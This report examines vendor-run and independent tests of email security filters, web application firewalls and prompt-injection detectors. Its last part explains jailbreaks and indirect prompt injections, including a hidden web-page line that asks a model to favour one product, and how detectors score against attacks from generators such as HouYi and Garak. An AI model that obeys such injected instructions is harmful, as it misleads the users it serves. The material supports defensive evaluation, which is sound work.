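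Microsoft initially did not count a threat as missed by a gateway if the gateway's vendor removed it shortly after delivery. This rule favoured Defender's rivals, because Defender got no such allowance. In *From transparency to action*, published in March 2026, Microsoft began counting every threat that a gateway did not detect before delivery as a miss. Defender had the fewest misses under both definitions. Microsoft (2026) reports that Defender missed 59% fewer high-severity threats than the next-best gateway in data from February to April 2026.

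The way misses are detected is a bigger problem than the definition. When a gateway lets a threat through, Defender inspects the message next and may catch it, which reveals the gateway's miss. Customers who rely on Defender alone have no second filter, so Defender's misses come to light only if Microsoft's later scans find them or somebody reports them. The comparison therefore probably undercounts Defender's misses relative to its rivals', though nobody outside Microsoft can tell by how much. Companies that pay for a gateway may also attract more attacks than companies that don't, and dividing by the number of users does not correct for that.

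Microsoft asked SE Labs to review its method. SE Labs writes in *Why Independent Testing Matters More Than Ever in Email Security* that its feedback helped shape the method, and it praises Microsoft for defining catches and misses clearly. However, this was still a self-evaluation, since Microsoft collected and counted the data.

Microsoft measured how much each add-on product added to Defender's own catch. The average gain in the latest quarter was 16.85% for promotional mail but only 0.13% for malicious mail. In its second report, *Clarity in complexity*, Microsoft corrected an error in how it credited catches, after discussions with its partners. The average gain for promotional mail fell from 20% to 9.4% in that report, while the gain for spam rose from 0.51% to 1.65%. A quarter later, the gain for spam was 0.29%. The method and the mail both changed between the first two reports, so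 readers cannot attribute the differences between those reports to the products.

Check Point, one of the vendors in the add-on comparison, objects that Microsoft ignored most of what Check Point's product does. *Prevention Before the Inbox* says the company's filter holds messages and quarantines malicious ones before delivery, whereas Microsoft credited add-ons only for moving messages that had already reached a mailbox. If so, Microsoft's figure is weak evidence of how well Check Point's filter works. Check Point cites a ranking by the research firm Gartner that put it first of 14 vendors and Defender joint eighth, but the ranking is based on analysts' ratings, not detection rates. Trend Micro called Microsoft's method "a step forward" and replied mostly with a list of its product's features.

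Proofpoint replied with its own figures. On whether to believe a vendor's comparison of itself with others, it says "you shouldn't, but the data is still valuable." Across 696 customer assessments, it found that a median of 27.1% of the threats it blocked had got past Microsoft. This percentage is calculated only from threats that Proofpoint caught, so it excludes any that Proofpoint missed. The company says its method also identifies threats that Microsoft caught and Proofpoint missed, but its article gives no figure for those.

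Proofpoint also complains that Microsoft cannot see the threats that a gateway blocks before they reach Microsoft's systems. This is less of a problem for the gateway comparison than it seems, because misses per user can be compared without counting catches, as long as the customers face similar numbers of attacks.

Microsoft's 0.13% and Proofpoint's 27.1% concern different products and have different denominators, so they don't necessarily conflict. If Defender catches 100,000 malicious messages and a second filter catches 130 that Defender missed, the gain is 0.13% of Defender's catch. If the second filter's vendor counts only 480 difficult messages as threats, the same 130 are 27% of its total.

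### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks rarely reach decoy addresses, so laboratories have to write their own. For SE Labs' *Email Security Services* (2024), the testers invented a company with regular suppliers and partners, then sent it attacks modelled on the methods of real criminal and espionage groups. Some came from lookalike domains. In business email compromise, the attacker poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for money or information, often without a link or attachment for a filter to examine. The social engineering messages included fake lottery wins and blackmail in the name of the FBI.

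The table shows how many of these threats Google Workspace Enterprise Plus, Google's email service for businesses, detected in July and August 2024.

| Type of threat | Sent | Detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 300 | 267 | 89% |
| Malware | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Business email compromise | 26 | 4 | 15% |
| Social engineering | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| All | 486 | 305 | 63% |

SE Labs' chart shows 18% for business email compromise, but its counts work out to 15%. With only 26 such messages, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 6% to 34%. The 100 social engineering messages are variants of six scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent messages would be.

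Trend Micro's product detected all 486 threats, although it left 11 in the junk folder with their malicious content intact. It also delivered all 110 legitimate messages, while Google quarantined 11. Google's filter did worse on both kinds of error, so a stricter or looser threshold cannot explain the difference. Google's 10% false positive rate is unlikely to hold for everyday mail, because SE Labs wrote the legitimate messages itself and few businesses would put up with losing one real email in ten.

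The 63% depends heavily on SE Labs' choice of threats, more than half of which were phishing. If the four types were weighted equally, the average would be 40%. For a company mainly worried about forged payment requests, the 15% is more relevant than either average.

These results are compatible with a catch rate of 99.9% for all unwanted mail. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 unwanted messages, of which 100 resemble SE Labs' threats. If its filter misses 37 of those 100 and 50 of the other 99,900, it misses 87 in total, a catch rate of 99.91%. The one-in-1,000 share is an assumption, but the example shows why the gap between 63% and 99.9% does not measure how far Google overstated its performance. The rare threats barely lower the overall rate in this example, but they make up more than 40% of the unwanted messages that reach recipients.

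SE Labs' scoring can make a filter look even worse. A threat that the filter stops outright earns ten points, and one that reaches the inbox loses ten. If a filter either stops or delivers every threat, a detection rate d becomes a score of d − (1 − d), or 2d − 1, so a filter that stops half of the threats scores zero. Google's 63% became a "protection accuracy" of 26%. In its summary, SE Labs describes this as protection against 26% of the threats, which contradicts its own counts. It also says Google correctly identified 80% of legitimate mail, although 99 of the 110 messages, or 90%, arrived.

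Vendors may repeat such scores as if they were rates. Microsoft (2022) reported that Defender blocked 97% of emails with threats and correctly identified 73% of legitimate ones in that year's SE Labs test. The 73% was more likely a score with penalties for each mistake. As a rate, it would mean that Defender mishandled more than a quarter of legitimate mail, which is unlikely for a product receiving SE Labs' highest award, as Microsoft was announcing.

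SE Labs' total accuracy scores, which combine results for threats and legitimate mail, have also varied widely between years. Google's business service scored 42% in *Enterprise Email Security Services* (2020), 27% in *Email Security Services* (2022), 50% in *Email Security Services* (2023) and 36% in 2024. Microsoft's paid filter rose from 28% in 2020 to 89% in 2022, then scored 84% in 2023. Both the products and the attacks changed between tests, so comparisons within a year are safer than comparisons across years. The email test of March and April 2026 covered only Cisco's product, according to SE Labs' *All reports*, so it allows no comparison with competitors or across years. Cisco's *Independent testing confirms Secure Email Threat Defense's email security strength* advertises the product's total accuracy of 94% in that test.

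Another vendor, Varonis, did commission a comparison with competitors, from the testing company Tolly. According to Tolly's *Reports & Publications*, the test compared Varonis's filter with Defender, Mimecast and Abnormal Security on 253 malicious emails, some of them from Varonis's own phishing database. This could favour Varonis, because it may have seen those threats before, and its database may contain many threats that it caught and others missed.

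## Web application firewalls: one product under two testers

Two yearly tests of web application firewalls (WAFs) reached nearly opposite results for Imperva's cloud product. SecureIQLab, an outside laboratory, gave it the highest security score of twelve products, 98.8%, in its *Cloud WAAP v3.0 CyberRisk Validation Comparative Report* (2024). Open-appsec, which makes a competing WAF, measured its detection rate at 12%, the lowest in *Best WAF Solutions in 2024-2025*. Bias is an obvious possible explanation, but the two tests also used different attacks, settings and scores.

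### The comparison by a competitor

open-appsec is an open-source WAF from Check Point, which also sells it as CloudGuard WAF. The comparison has had three editions, with tests in July 2023, in October and November 2024, and at the end of 2025. Each is a self-evaluation that includes rival products.

A program sends recorded requests to each WAF and logs which ones it blocks. The current corpus contains 1,040,242 legitimate requests, which open-appsec recorded while browsing, signing up for accounts, searching, filling shopping carts and uploading files on 692 real websites, 404 of them shops. The attacks are 73,924 malicious inputs that the German firm mgm security partners collected from public lists. They include SQL injection (database commands entered where a site expects ordinary text), cross-site scripting (code that runs in another visitor's browser) and path traversal (requests for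 files outside the public part of a site). The latest edition added 360 more attacks.

In the project's setup guide, open-appsec's *WAF Comparison Project (WCP)*, each WAF sits in front of a dummy server that answers "OK" to every request. The test therefore shows whether a WAF blocks a suspicious request, but not whether the request could have harmed a real site.

open-appsec ranks the products by balanced accuracy. The table combines the results in open-appsec's *Best WAF Solutions in 2023*, the 2024-2025 edition and open-appsec's *Best WAF Solutions in 2026*. It leaves out AWS with extra rules from F5, which scored almost the same as AWS alone in the last two editions.

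| Product and setting | Balanced accuracy, 2023 | Balanced accuracy, 2024 | Balanced accuracy, 2025 | Detection rate, 2025 | False positive rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open-appsec, Critical | 96.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.56% |
| open-appsec, Default | 97.3% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 0.99% |
| F5 NGINX App Protect, Default | 88.1% | 88.0% | 94.1% | 91.0% | 2.9% |
| F5 BIG-IP | – | 88.0% | 88.1% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
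| AWS | 86.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 79.9% | 6.0% |
| ModSecurity (open-source) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 86.8% | 92.3% | 18.6% |
| F5 NGINX App Protect, Strict | 92.5% | 86.9% | 86.3% | 97.9% | 25.4% |
| Cloudflare | 84.6% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 63.5% | 0.06% |
| Fortinet | – | 74.0% | 74.4% | 70.1% | 21.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.1% | 71.6% | 71.6% | 97.5% | 54.4% |
| Google Cloud Armor | – | 66.6% | 67.0% | 91.0% | 57.0% |
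| Barracuda | – | – | 58.1% | 34.3% | 18.2% |
| Imperva | – | 56.0% | – | – | – |

open-appsec's own product came first every time. Below it, the order depended partly on the legitimate requests. The 2023 edition used 973,964 requests from only 185 sites, and Azure's false positive rate on them was 38.3%. On the new corpus it was 54.2%, although Azure still used the same set of rules. Its detection rate on the unchanged attacks fell by just one point, so most of the rise in false positives probably came from the change of websites. Because requests to one site resemble each other, the number of sites is a better guide than the million requests to how much evidence the corpus contains.

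The ranking also depends heavily on balanced accuracy, which gives 1% of attacks the same weight as 1% of legitimate requests. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, missing one attack counts as much as refusing 999 legitimate requests. This is how Google's configuration, which refused more than half of all legitimate requests, ranked above Imperva's, which refused nine in 100,000.

Even first place depends on the choice of measure. At the same assumed base rate, 100,000 requests would include 100 attacks. open-appsec's Critical setting, which blocks only when the engine is most confident, would miss at most one of them and block about 560 legitimate requests. Cloudflare's firewall would miss about 37 attacks and block 60 legitimate requests. On these figures, open-appsec is the better choice if a missed attack does more than about 14 times as much harm as a blocked legitimate request. That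 is likely for a bank but less certain for a small site with little to steal.

open-appsec ran the products on default settings without tuning, and added a second profile where a product had one. Even so, the testers had to make choices. They switched on both of Cloudflare's rule sets and selected a sensitivity level for Google. Barracuda's default policy blocked nearly everything, so they turned off the limit responsible. Each choice can be reasonable, but a competitor made all of them.

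### SecureIQLab's tests

SecureIQLab, based in Austin, Texas, tests cloud services that protect websites and APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Its 2024 test used more than 3,500 attacks in 11 categories. The categories covered the most serious risks listed by OWASP, a web security organisation, along with malicious bots, attempts to overload a site, and weaknesses in the security product itself.

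A separate operational score covers 39 features in five areas: deployment, management, risk management, scaling and logging. SecureIQLab plots the two scores against each other and sorts the products into four classes, from "Leader" down to "Upcomer". A product with a good operational score may save a buyer work, but the score isn't evidence that the product stops attacks.

The security score isn't a plain detection rate either. SecureIQLab also published each product's precision, recall and Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely a filter's decisions match the truth. It counted benign requests as the positives, so its "recall" is the share of admitted requests that were benign. Since the products blocked almost no benign requests, the ordinary detection rate can be recovered:

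detection rate = MCC² / SecureIQLab's "recall"

By this formula, Airlock blocked about 94% of attacks and Barracuda about 83%. Yet Airlock's security score was lower, at 64.8% against Barracuda's 79.8%. Categories with few attacks probably count heavily in the score, so a buyer who cares mainly about ordinary web attacks could draw the wrong conclusion from it.

SecureIQLab used 1,360 attack techniques for the next version, 4.0. SecureIQLab (2025) reported an average security score of 74.5% for 11 vendors, down from about 85% a year earlier. The average score on attacks against APIs was 55.0%. The two tests used different attacks, so the drop does not show that the products became worse.

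Both tests have gaps in their published results. In 2024, SecureIQLab attempted to test 15 products but printed "Contact SecureIQLab" instead of scores for Akamai, Fastly and Radware. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application Firewall V4.0 Test Q1 2025* (2025) lists the products of F5, Fastly, Google and Radware as "Not disclosed", although F5 and Google had received public scores the year before. The draft test plan, SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Validation Methodology V3.9* (2024), lets vendors withdraw only for limited reasons, including that SecureIQLab considers publication contrary to the public interest. If a vendor withdraws after the test, its result stays unpublished. AMTSO's listing gives no reason for the four omissions, so they are not evidence of poor results, but they make the published average less informative about the market.

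Version 5.0 of SecureIQLab's methodology came out in August 2026 and added attacks on AI applications. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application and API Protection CyberRisk Methodology v5.0* (2026) lists 12 vendors, including Check Point and, again, F5. Imperva scored 100%, Akamai 90.9%, AWS 76.3% and Cloudflare 60.9%, according to Softprom's *SecureIQLab 2026 Cloud WAAP Report* (2026). Softprom, which distributes all four products, put Cloudflare "among the leaders" in its headline, although SecureIQLab had placed Cloudflare in the lowest class.

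Thales' *SecureIQLab 2026 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Validation Report* advertises "Zero False Positives" for Imperva, which Thales owns. The test contained 1,487 legitimate scenarios, so by the rule of three, Imperva could still wrongly block up to 0.2% of similar traffic.

SecureIQLab has also tested cloud firewalls, which filter network traffic in general, not only web requests. SecureIQLab (2026) ran about 4,500 attacks against 12 of them and gave security scores from 36.3% to 98.5%. The average security score was 66.7%, compared with 84.4% for operational efficiency and 94.3% for compliance, so a buyer who averaged the three would overestimate the firewalls' security. The laboratory paid for this test itself, but it sells vendors reprints and licences to display its badges. The published score of 36.3% is some evidence that it does not flatter every product, though vendors with high scores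 are the most likely to buy badges.

### Where the two series overlap

The table compares SecureIQLab's 2024 scores with open-appsec's results from later that year, except that Barracuda's open-appsec result is from 2025. The last column comes from the formula above and could be off by a point or two because SecureIQLab rounded its statistics.

| Product | Detection rate (open-appsec) | False positive rate (open-appsec) | Security score (SecureIQLab) | Implied detection rate (SecureIQLab) |
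|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperva | 12.0% | 0.009% | 98.8% | 99% |
| Fortinet FortiWeb | 69.0% | 20.9% | 96.4% | 97% |
| Microsoft Azure | 97.5% | 54.2% | 87.7% | 92% |
| AWS | 79.8% | 5.8% | 83.1% | 88% |
| Cloudflare | 69.3% | 0.06% | 81.8% | 91% |
| Google Cloud Armor | 83.5% | 50.3% | 80.3% | 92% |
| Barracuda | 34.3% | 18.2% | 79.8% | 83% |

F5 is missing because the two testers chose different F5 products. For the six products with 2024 results from both testers, the rank correlation between open-appsec's detection rates and SecureIQLab's security scores is −0.6 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). Six products are too few to show that the two rankings are opposed, but nothing suggests that they agree.

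The two testers found very different false positive rates for Azure and Google. SecureIQLab ran more than 6,500 legitimate test cases simulating customers browsing and buying, and no product blocked more than 0.1% of them. open-appsec replayed legitimate traffic from hundreds of unrelated sites through an untuned WAF, and Azure blocked 54% of it. Both results are believable, because SecureIQLab tested tuned products on a much narrower range of traffic. A company protects its own sites and can add exceptions for the requests they normally receive, so 54% is far too pessimistic for a properly configured WAF, but it is a fair warning about using Azure's default rules without tuning them.

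Tuning probably also explains why Azure's detection rate is lower in SecureIQLab's test, since exceptions that let through more legitimate requests tend to let through more attacks. Tuning can't fully explain Fortinet's results, which were worse on both kinds of error in open-appsec's test. For Fortinet, open-appsec tested the hosted service, while SecureIQLab ran the software on a virtual machine. The testers also used different attacks. Barracuda also did worse on both kinds of error in open-appsec's test, and its two results are more than a year apart.

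Imperva's 87-point difference is the hardest to explain. In open-appsec's test, Imperva's default configuration blocked so little traffic of any kind that much of its protection may not have been active. SecureIQLab follows the vendor's deployment advice where it is available and sets up a policy for the applications under test. The choice of attacks may also matter, because a WAF could reasonably admit a malformed request that no real server would act on, and open-appsec would count that as a miss. We can't distinguish these explanations from the published rates without a breakdown of what Imperva let through.

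SecureIQLab's scores also vary considerably from year to year. Akamai bought a custom version of the 2025 results covering itself and three rivals, according to the cover of Akamai's *2025 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Comparative Vendor Report* (2025). The accompanying summary, SecureIQLab's *2025 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Comparative Vendor Report*, puts Akamai 109% ahead of AWS in security. Since Akamai's score cannot exceed 100%, AWS scored at most 48%, compared with 83.1% in 2024 and 76.3% in 2026. Meanwhile, AWS's detection rate in open-appsec's test moved from 79.8% to 79.9%. open-appsec's results are steadier largely because it reuses nearly all its test items, while SecureIQLab changes its attacks with each version. Reusing test items makes it easier to track a product over time but does not make the attacks more realistic.

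### Rivals' objections

Imperva's *Evaluating the Security Efficacy of Web Application Firewalls (WAFs)* criticises a "recent WAF comparison project" that a vendor guided and presented as open source. The paper does not name the project, but the description fits open-appsec's. Imperva objects that the test relied mainly on cross-site scripting and path traversal, neglected more dangerous attacks, and used many malformed requests that most web servers would reject. Imperva also says the testers ran some WAFs in alert mode, which reports attacks without blocking them.

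open-appsec's published method answers part of this. Its program checks that each WAF is set to block before the test begins, and the attack set does include command execution, one of the dangerous types that Imperva mentions. It lists no category for server-side request forgery, another of Imperva's examples, in which an attacker makes a server contact other machines. On alert mode, both companies could be right. If a WAF blocks some attacks by default and only reports others, it would pass the initial check and then miss most of the test.

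A second run in 2025 might have settled the matter. But according to open-appsec, soon after the test started, Imperva's service began redirecting every request, legitimate or malicious, to a non-existent address containing Check Point's name. open-appsec concluded that somebody had configured the service to recognise its test program, and it disqualified Imperva. This is a rival's account, though the detail about the address makes an ordinary malfunction unlikely. The 2026 edition still displays Imperva's result from the single disputed run in 2024, with a note, and describes Imperva as having the lowest detection rate.

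Imperva does very well in SecureIQLab's tests and praises them. It was also the only vendor in versions 4.0 and 5.0 to take the role of participant, which carries audit rights. Its one published criticism, in AMTSO's record of version 4.0, is that the false positive test was too easy, because vendors averaged 97.91%. The objection is sound, since a test that nearly everyone passes cannot help a buyer choose. It is also in Imperva's interest, because a harder test would favour a product that rarely blocks legitimate traffic. AMTSO (2025) confirmed that version 4.0 met its standard, which covers matters such as notice to vendors, disclosure of funding and a process for disputes, but not whether the attacks are representative.

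### What open data repairs

open-appsec publishes its test program and both parts of its corpus, so a sceptic can inspect the attacks, discard any that seem unrealistic and rerun the test with different settings. SecureIQLab publishes its methods and scores, but an outsider cannot repeat its test from these. On this point, the competitor's test is the more open of the two.

The detailed results also contradict some of Check Point's advertising. Check Point's *WAF Security Test Results* claims that CloudGuard WAF detected the most attacks in the 2024 test, 99.3%, and wrongly blocked the fewest legitimate requests, 0.81%. The 99.3% comes from the Default setting and the 0.81% from the Critical setting, so no customer would get both figures. Mixing the settings made little difference here, because the Critical setting alone detected 99.1% of attacks. But the claim about false positives is wrong,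 since Cloudflare's rate was 0.06% and Imperva's was 0.009%. Check Point's *WAF Security Test Results 2026* similarly refers to "14 leading WAF vendors", but the test had 14 product configurations from about ten makers, and one of those results was a year old.

Anyone repeating the whole comparison needs the download, access to every rival product, and enough knowledge to configure each one fairly. In *WAF Comparison Project*, a thread on Check Point's user forum, someone who ran the test reports that it took more than 12 hours and asks how to view the results. The thread shows no replies. The newer version of the test produces a report automatically.

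Publishing a test does little to offset the advantage of having written it. Check Point's developers could study the new legitimate requests before any competitor saw them, and the attacks have been public since at least 2023. When the corpus grew to 692 sites, the false positive rates of Azure, AWS, ModSecurity and App Protect's Strict setting all rose, while that of open-appsec's Default setting fell from 4.3% to 1.4%. Its developers attribute the drop to a new version of its machine-learning engine. That may be true, but tuning the engine on the test data would produce the same pattern, and the published files do not show what data they trained it on. Competitors can also learn from a public test. App Protect's Default setting detected 77.9% of attacks in 2024 and 91.0% in 2025, on nearly the same set.

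Few neutral tools exist for testing a WAF. O'Neil (2021), in *Open Source WAF testing tools*, had found five free programs, all made by WAF vendors, and asked a security mailing list for others. Some of open-appsec's test attacks come from one of the five, Wallarm's GoTestWAF, which Imperva also recommends to customers who want to run their own tests.

The most useful check on open-appsec's ranking would be Check Point's score from an outside laboratory. SecureIQLab tested CloudGuard WAF in 2025 and 2026, and its *Bridging the Security Intelligence Gap* lists a separate 2025 report on the product, available with a free membership. Imperva writes that some products that did well in vendors' tests did worse in SecureIQLab's, but it doesn't name them or give figures. A buyer considering CloudGuard should read the separate 2025 report before relying on the 99%, and then run the WAF in reporting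 mode on a copy of the company's own traffic, because neither tester's corpus can replace that traffic.

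## Prompt-injection detectors: makers' scores and outside results

Leading antivirus programs have each had several recent outside tests, but buyers of prompt-injection detectors must rely mostly on the makers' own figures, a handful of academic comparisons and a few vendor-ordered laboratory tests. The makers' figures are usually above 90%, while academics have often measured detection rates around 50% or lower. Different attacks and thresholds explain much of this gap, as they did for web application firewalls. Meta's own published detection rates for a single detector range from 21.2% to 99.9%, depending on the attacks and threshold used.

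### Meta's figures for Prompt Guard

Meta released Prompt Guard in July 2024 as a free download. It is a small language model that sorts text into three classes: benign, "jailbreak" (an open attempt to override the model's instructions) and "injection" (instructions that seem out of place, such as a web page's hidden request to the model). Meta advises developers to check users' messages for jailbreaks only, and third-party text for both.

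The first five rows of the table come from Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024). The last row comes from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* (2025), which compares the detector with its successor.

| Test set | Detection rate | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from the same datasets as the training data | 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.997 |
| Injections from the same datasets as the training data | 99.5% | 0.8% | 1.000 |
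| New jailbreak set, English | 97.5% | 3.9% | 0.975 |
| New jailbreak set, eight languages | 91.5% | 5.3% | 0.959 |
| Indirect injections | 71.4% | 1.0% | 0.966 |
| Private jailbreak set, English (2025) | 21.2% | 1.0% | 0.987 |

Meta measured the 99.9% detection rate on prompts that came from the training datasets but weren't used in training. Detectors usually do very well on such data, and Meta warned that the result doesn't reflect performance in new uses. The 97.5% rate comes from a dataset not used in training, where the false positive rate is about ten times as high.

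The 71.4% is for a different task, detecting indirect injections, which sit inside documents that the model reads. Meta chose difficult examples from the CyberSecEval benchmark, with similar clean documents for comparison.

Most of the difference between the 21.2% and the 97.5%, which are both for unfamiliar jailbreaks in English, probably comes from the threshold. In 2024 Meta accepted a false positive rate of 3.9% on the new jailbreaks, whereas in 2025 it set the threshold so that the rate was 1%. The AUC of 0.987 implies that, on the same private prompts, the detector that caught 21.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1% would catch at least about 80% at 3.9%. The AUC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate, so an area of 0.013 lies above the curve. The detection rate is at most 21.2% over the first 1% of the horizontal axis, so that stretch accounts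 for at least 0.01 × 0.788 = 0.0079 of the area above the curve and leaves at most 0.0051 for the rest. If the detector caught a share t of attacks at a false positive rate of 3.9%, the stretch between 1% and 3.9% would account for at least 0.029 × (1 − t), so t must be at least about 0.8.

This can happen when a few benign prompts get very high scores. The top 1% of benign prompts outscored 79% of the attacks. These high scores barely affect AUC, which is even higher on the private set than on the other new jailbreaks and the indirect injections. A buyer who needs few false alarms should ask for the detection rate at a low false positive rate.

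Meta changed the training method for version 2 to penalise overconfidence on benign prompts. The larger of the two new models caught 97.5% of the private jailbreaks at the 1% threshold, and the smaller one caught 88.7%. By coincidence, the first version also scored 97.5% on the new jailbreaks in 2024, so comparing only the headline figures would suggest no progress.

Version 2 also has a narrower task, flagging only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped the "injection" label because it had found the category "too broad to be useful". Its 2024 example of an injection was a line on a web page asking the model to recommend one product over all others. Version 2 could let that line through and still work as designed. Meta published no new figure comparable to the 71.4%, so it is unclear whether detection of indirect injections improved.

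Meta tested version 2 on AgentDojo, the benchmark of AI agents carrying out tasks. It compared the share of attacks each detector prevented when the agents could lose at most 3% of their usefulness. The larger version 2 model prevented 81.2%, version 1 prevented 67.6% and ProtectAI's detector prevented 22.2%. In an outside test that partly supports Meta's results, Liu found that the two version 2 models flagged at most 0.6% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, while version 2 of ProtectAI's detector flagged 30.1% and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. A detector with that many false alarms needs a much higher threshold for flagging to stay within a 3% loss, and would then miss more attacks. The low false alarm rate of Meta's models doesn't confirm the 81.2%, though, because a detector can also avoid false alarms by flagging very little.

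### Lakera's PINT benchmark

Lakera sells a detector called Lakera Guard and runs a benchmark, the Prompt Injection Test (PINT), that ranks it against others. Lakera (2024) describes PINT as a neutral way to compare detectors. The benchmark's 3,007 English inputs consist of injections from public datasets and Lakera's own database, jailbreaks, ordinary chats, public documents, and harmless inputs that resemble attacks. Some injections are buried in much longer documents.

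Lakera Guard leads the table with 98.1%, measured in June 2024. AWS Bedrock Guardrails follows with 92.8%, then version 2 of ProtectAI's detector with 91.6%, Meta's first Prompt Guard with 90.4% and Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield with 84.3%. Four freely downloadable detectors score between 56% and 63%. In the March 2025 copy of the table, the AWS score dates from February 2025 and the others from April to July 2024. The products have changed since then, so these scores are out of date for a buyer in late 2026.

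Lakera publishes one percentage per product, without separate detection and false positive rates, and does not define the score in its description of the benchmark. The score cannot be plain accuracy, because 98.0964% of 3,007 inputs is not a whole number. It is more likely an average of rates for different kinds of input, such as balanced accuracy. If so, 98.1% could mean, for example, that Lakera Guard missed 3.8% of attacks and raised no false alarms, or that it caught every attack and flagged 3.8% of the harmless inputs.

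The inputs are private so that developers cannot train their detectors on them. Researchers and vendors can apply for access, but Lakera decides who gets it. Lakera says it has never trained Lakera Guard directly on the PINT inputs and never will. That would rule out memorised answers, but some of the attacks come from Lakera's own database, and Lakera Guard may have learned from other entries in it. The database includes inputs to Lakera's online game Gandalf, in which players write prompt injections. Training on similar data can help considerably. In Meta's results, Prompt Guard had far fewer false alarms on unseen prompts from familiar datasets than on prompts from a new one.

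Lakera also chose how to run its competitors' products. It scored Meta's detector, Prompt Guard, on jailbreak detection alone and treated indirect injections as outside the benchmark's scope. But an injection buried in a long document is close to the case for which Meta recommends using both the jailbreak and injection labels. With both, Prompt Guard would have caught at least as many attacks and probably raised more false alarms, so its score could have risen or fallen.

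### Seven tools and 500 prompts

*Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) is the fullest early comparison by outsiders. In August 2024, Palit and Woods, of the University of Edinburgh, searched for products that filter a language model's inputs or outputs. They found 13, nine proprietary and four open-source. They could test all four open-source tools but only three of the proprietary ones, because most vendors did not give them access.

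The researchers wrote or generated 500 prompts, 379 malicious and 121 benign, for four imaginary applications: a translation assistant, a banking chatbot, a tool that turns questions into database commands, and a general chatbot. They ran each prompt by itself through the tools, then with the application's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) in front of it. They also tested the tools on a public collection of 263 malicious and 399 benign prompts from the company deepset. For comparison, they asked an ordinary chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to classify the same prompts.

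The table gives detection rates, with false positive rates in brackets.

| Tool | Prompt alone | With system prompt | Deepset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50% (6%) | 71% (14%) | 71% (1%) |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36% (7%) | 48% (7%) | 39% (0%) |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30% (8%) | 32% (10%) | 44% (7%) |
| ProtectAI LLM Guard | 60% (12%) | 56% (36%) | 41% (1%) |
| Vigil | 52% (9%) | 42% (4%) | 45% (1%) |
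| LangKit similarity scanner | 22% (10%) | 45% (15%) | 54% (19%) |
| Rebuff | 84% (68%) | timed out | 76% (29%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% (44%) | 99% (86%) | 95% (43%) |

On prompts alone, Lakera Guard had a recall of 0.501 and a false positive rate of 0.057, compared with 0.364 and 0.066 for Azure Prompt Shield. Lakera Guard caught 52 more of the 379 attacks. If the attacks were independent, that difference would be too large to be due to chance, however much the two products' missed attacks overlapped. Lakera Guard wrongly flagged seven prompts and Azure Prompt Shield eight.

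Lakera Guard raised seven false alarms on 121 benign prompts, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 2.8% to 11.5%. Even at 2.8%, fewer than one alarm in 50 would be real if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack. The false-alarm rate might be lower in everyday traffic, because the researchers wrote 30 of the benign prompts to resemble attacks. If all seven false alarms came from those 30, Lakera Guard flagged 23% of them and none of the other 91. The published totals do not show whether this happened.

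Adding the system prompt led Lakera Guard to catch 79 more of the same attacks but also increased its false alarms from 7 to 17. LLM Guard's false positive rate tripled, perhaps because it misclassified the operator's instructions as an injection. A developer who passes a detector the whole conversation may therefore get quite different results from one who passes only the user's message.

GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest accuracy on prompts alone, 84.8%, mainly because it flagged most of them. Since 76% of the prompts in the corpus are malicious, a filter that flagged every prompt would be 76% accurate. Rebuff, the second most accurate, flagged two-thirds of the benign prompts and took 29 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.07 seconds for Lakera Guard. Palit and Woods concluded that the false positive rates of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Rebuff make them unusable in practice.

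The mix of prompts also distorts the comparison with the Deepset collection. Every tool was more accurate on Deepset than on the researchers' own corpus, but LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff had lower detection rates there. Palit and Woods nevertheless write that all the tools detected better on Deepset, and suggest that its attacks are simpler or that some tools had trained on them. Benign prompts make up 60% of Deepset and only 24% of the researchers' corpus, so a tool that rarely flags anything is more accurate on Deepset without being better at detecting attacks. The accuracy of LangKit's other scanner rose from 34% to 61% while its detection rate fell from 13% to 2%. Lakera Guard and Azure Prompt Shield improved on both kinds of error, although Azure's detection rate rose by only about three points.

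### Results by source of attack

Palit and Woods wrote 81 of the attacks by hand and generated the rest with the programs HouYi (121), Garak (118) and PromptMap (59). Tools that did well against attacks from one source often did badly against those from another.

| Source of attack | LLM Guard | Lakera Guard | Azure Prompt Shield | Calypso AI Moderator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 51% | 25% | 17% | 42% |
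| HouYi | 54% | 78% | 46% | 5% |
| Garak | 98% | 58% | 54% | 63% |
| PromptMap | 12% | 14% | 7% | 0% |

These are detection rates for prompts without the system prompt. The first row differs from the published one, which contains an error. Palit and Woods report that GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the system prompt, missed every handwritten attack but caught 98.9% of all 379 attacks, which leaves only four misses. For LLM Guard, Azure and Calypso, the published number of handwritten misses equals the difference between the actual misses and the false alarms on benign prompts. Nearly all the benign prompts were also handwritten, so the calculation probably mixed the two. The first row above is therefore based on each tool's total misses minus its misses on the three programs' attacks.

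The correction also removes Palit and Woods's finding that the system prompt cut LLM Guard's misses on handwritten attacks from 31% to 5%. On the corrected count, LLM Guard missed 40 of the 81 attacks both with and without the prompt.

A tester who used only Garak's attacks would have measured a 98% detection rate for LLM Guard and ranked it far above Lakera Guard, while one who used only HouYi's would have ranked Lakera Guard well ahead. The overall detection rates of 60% and 50% are averages that depend on how many attacks the researchers took from each source.

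### Products in both tests

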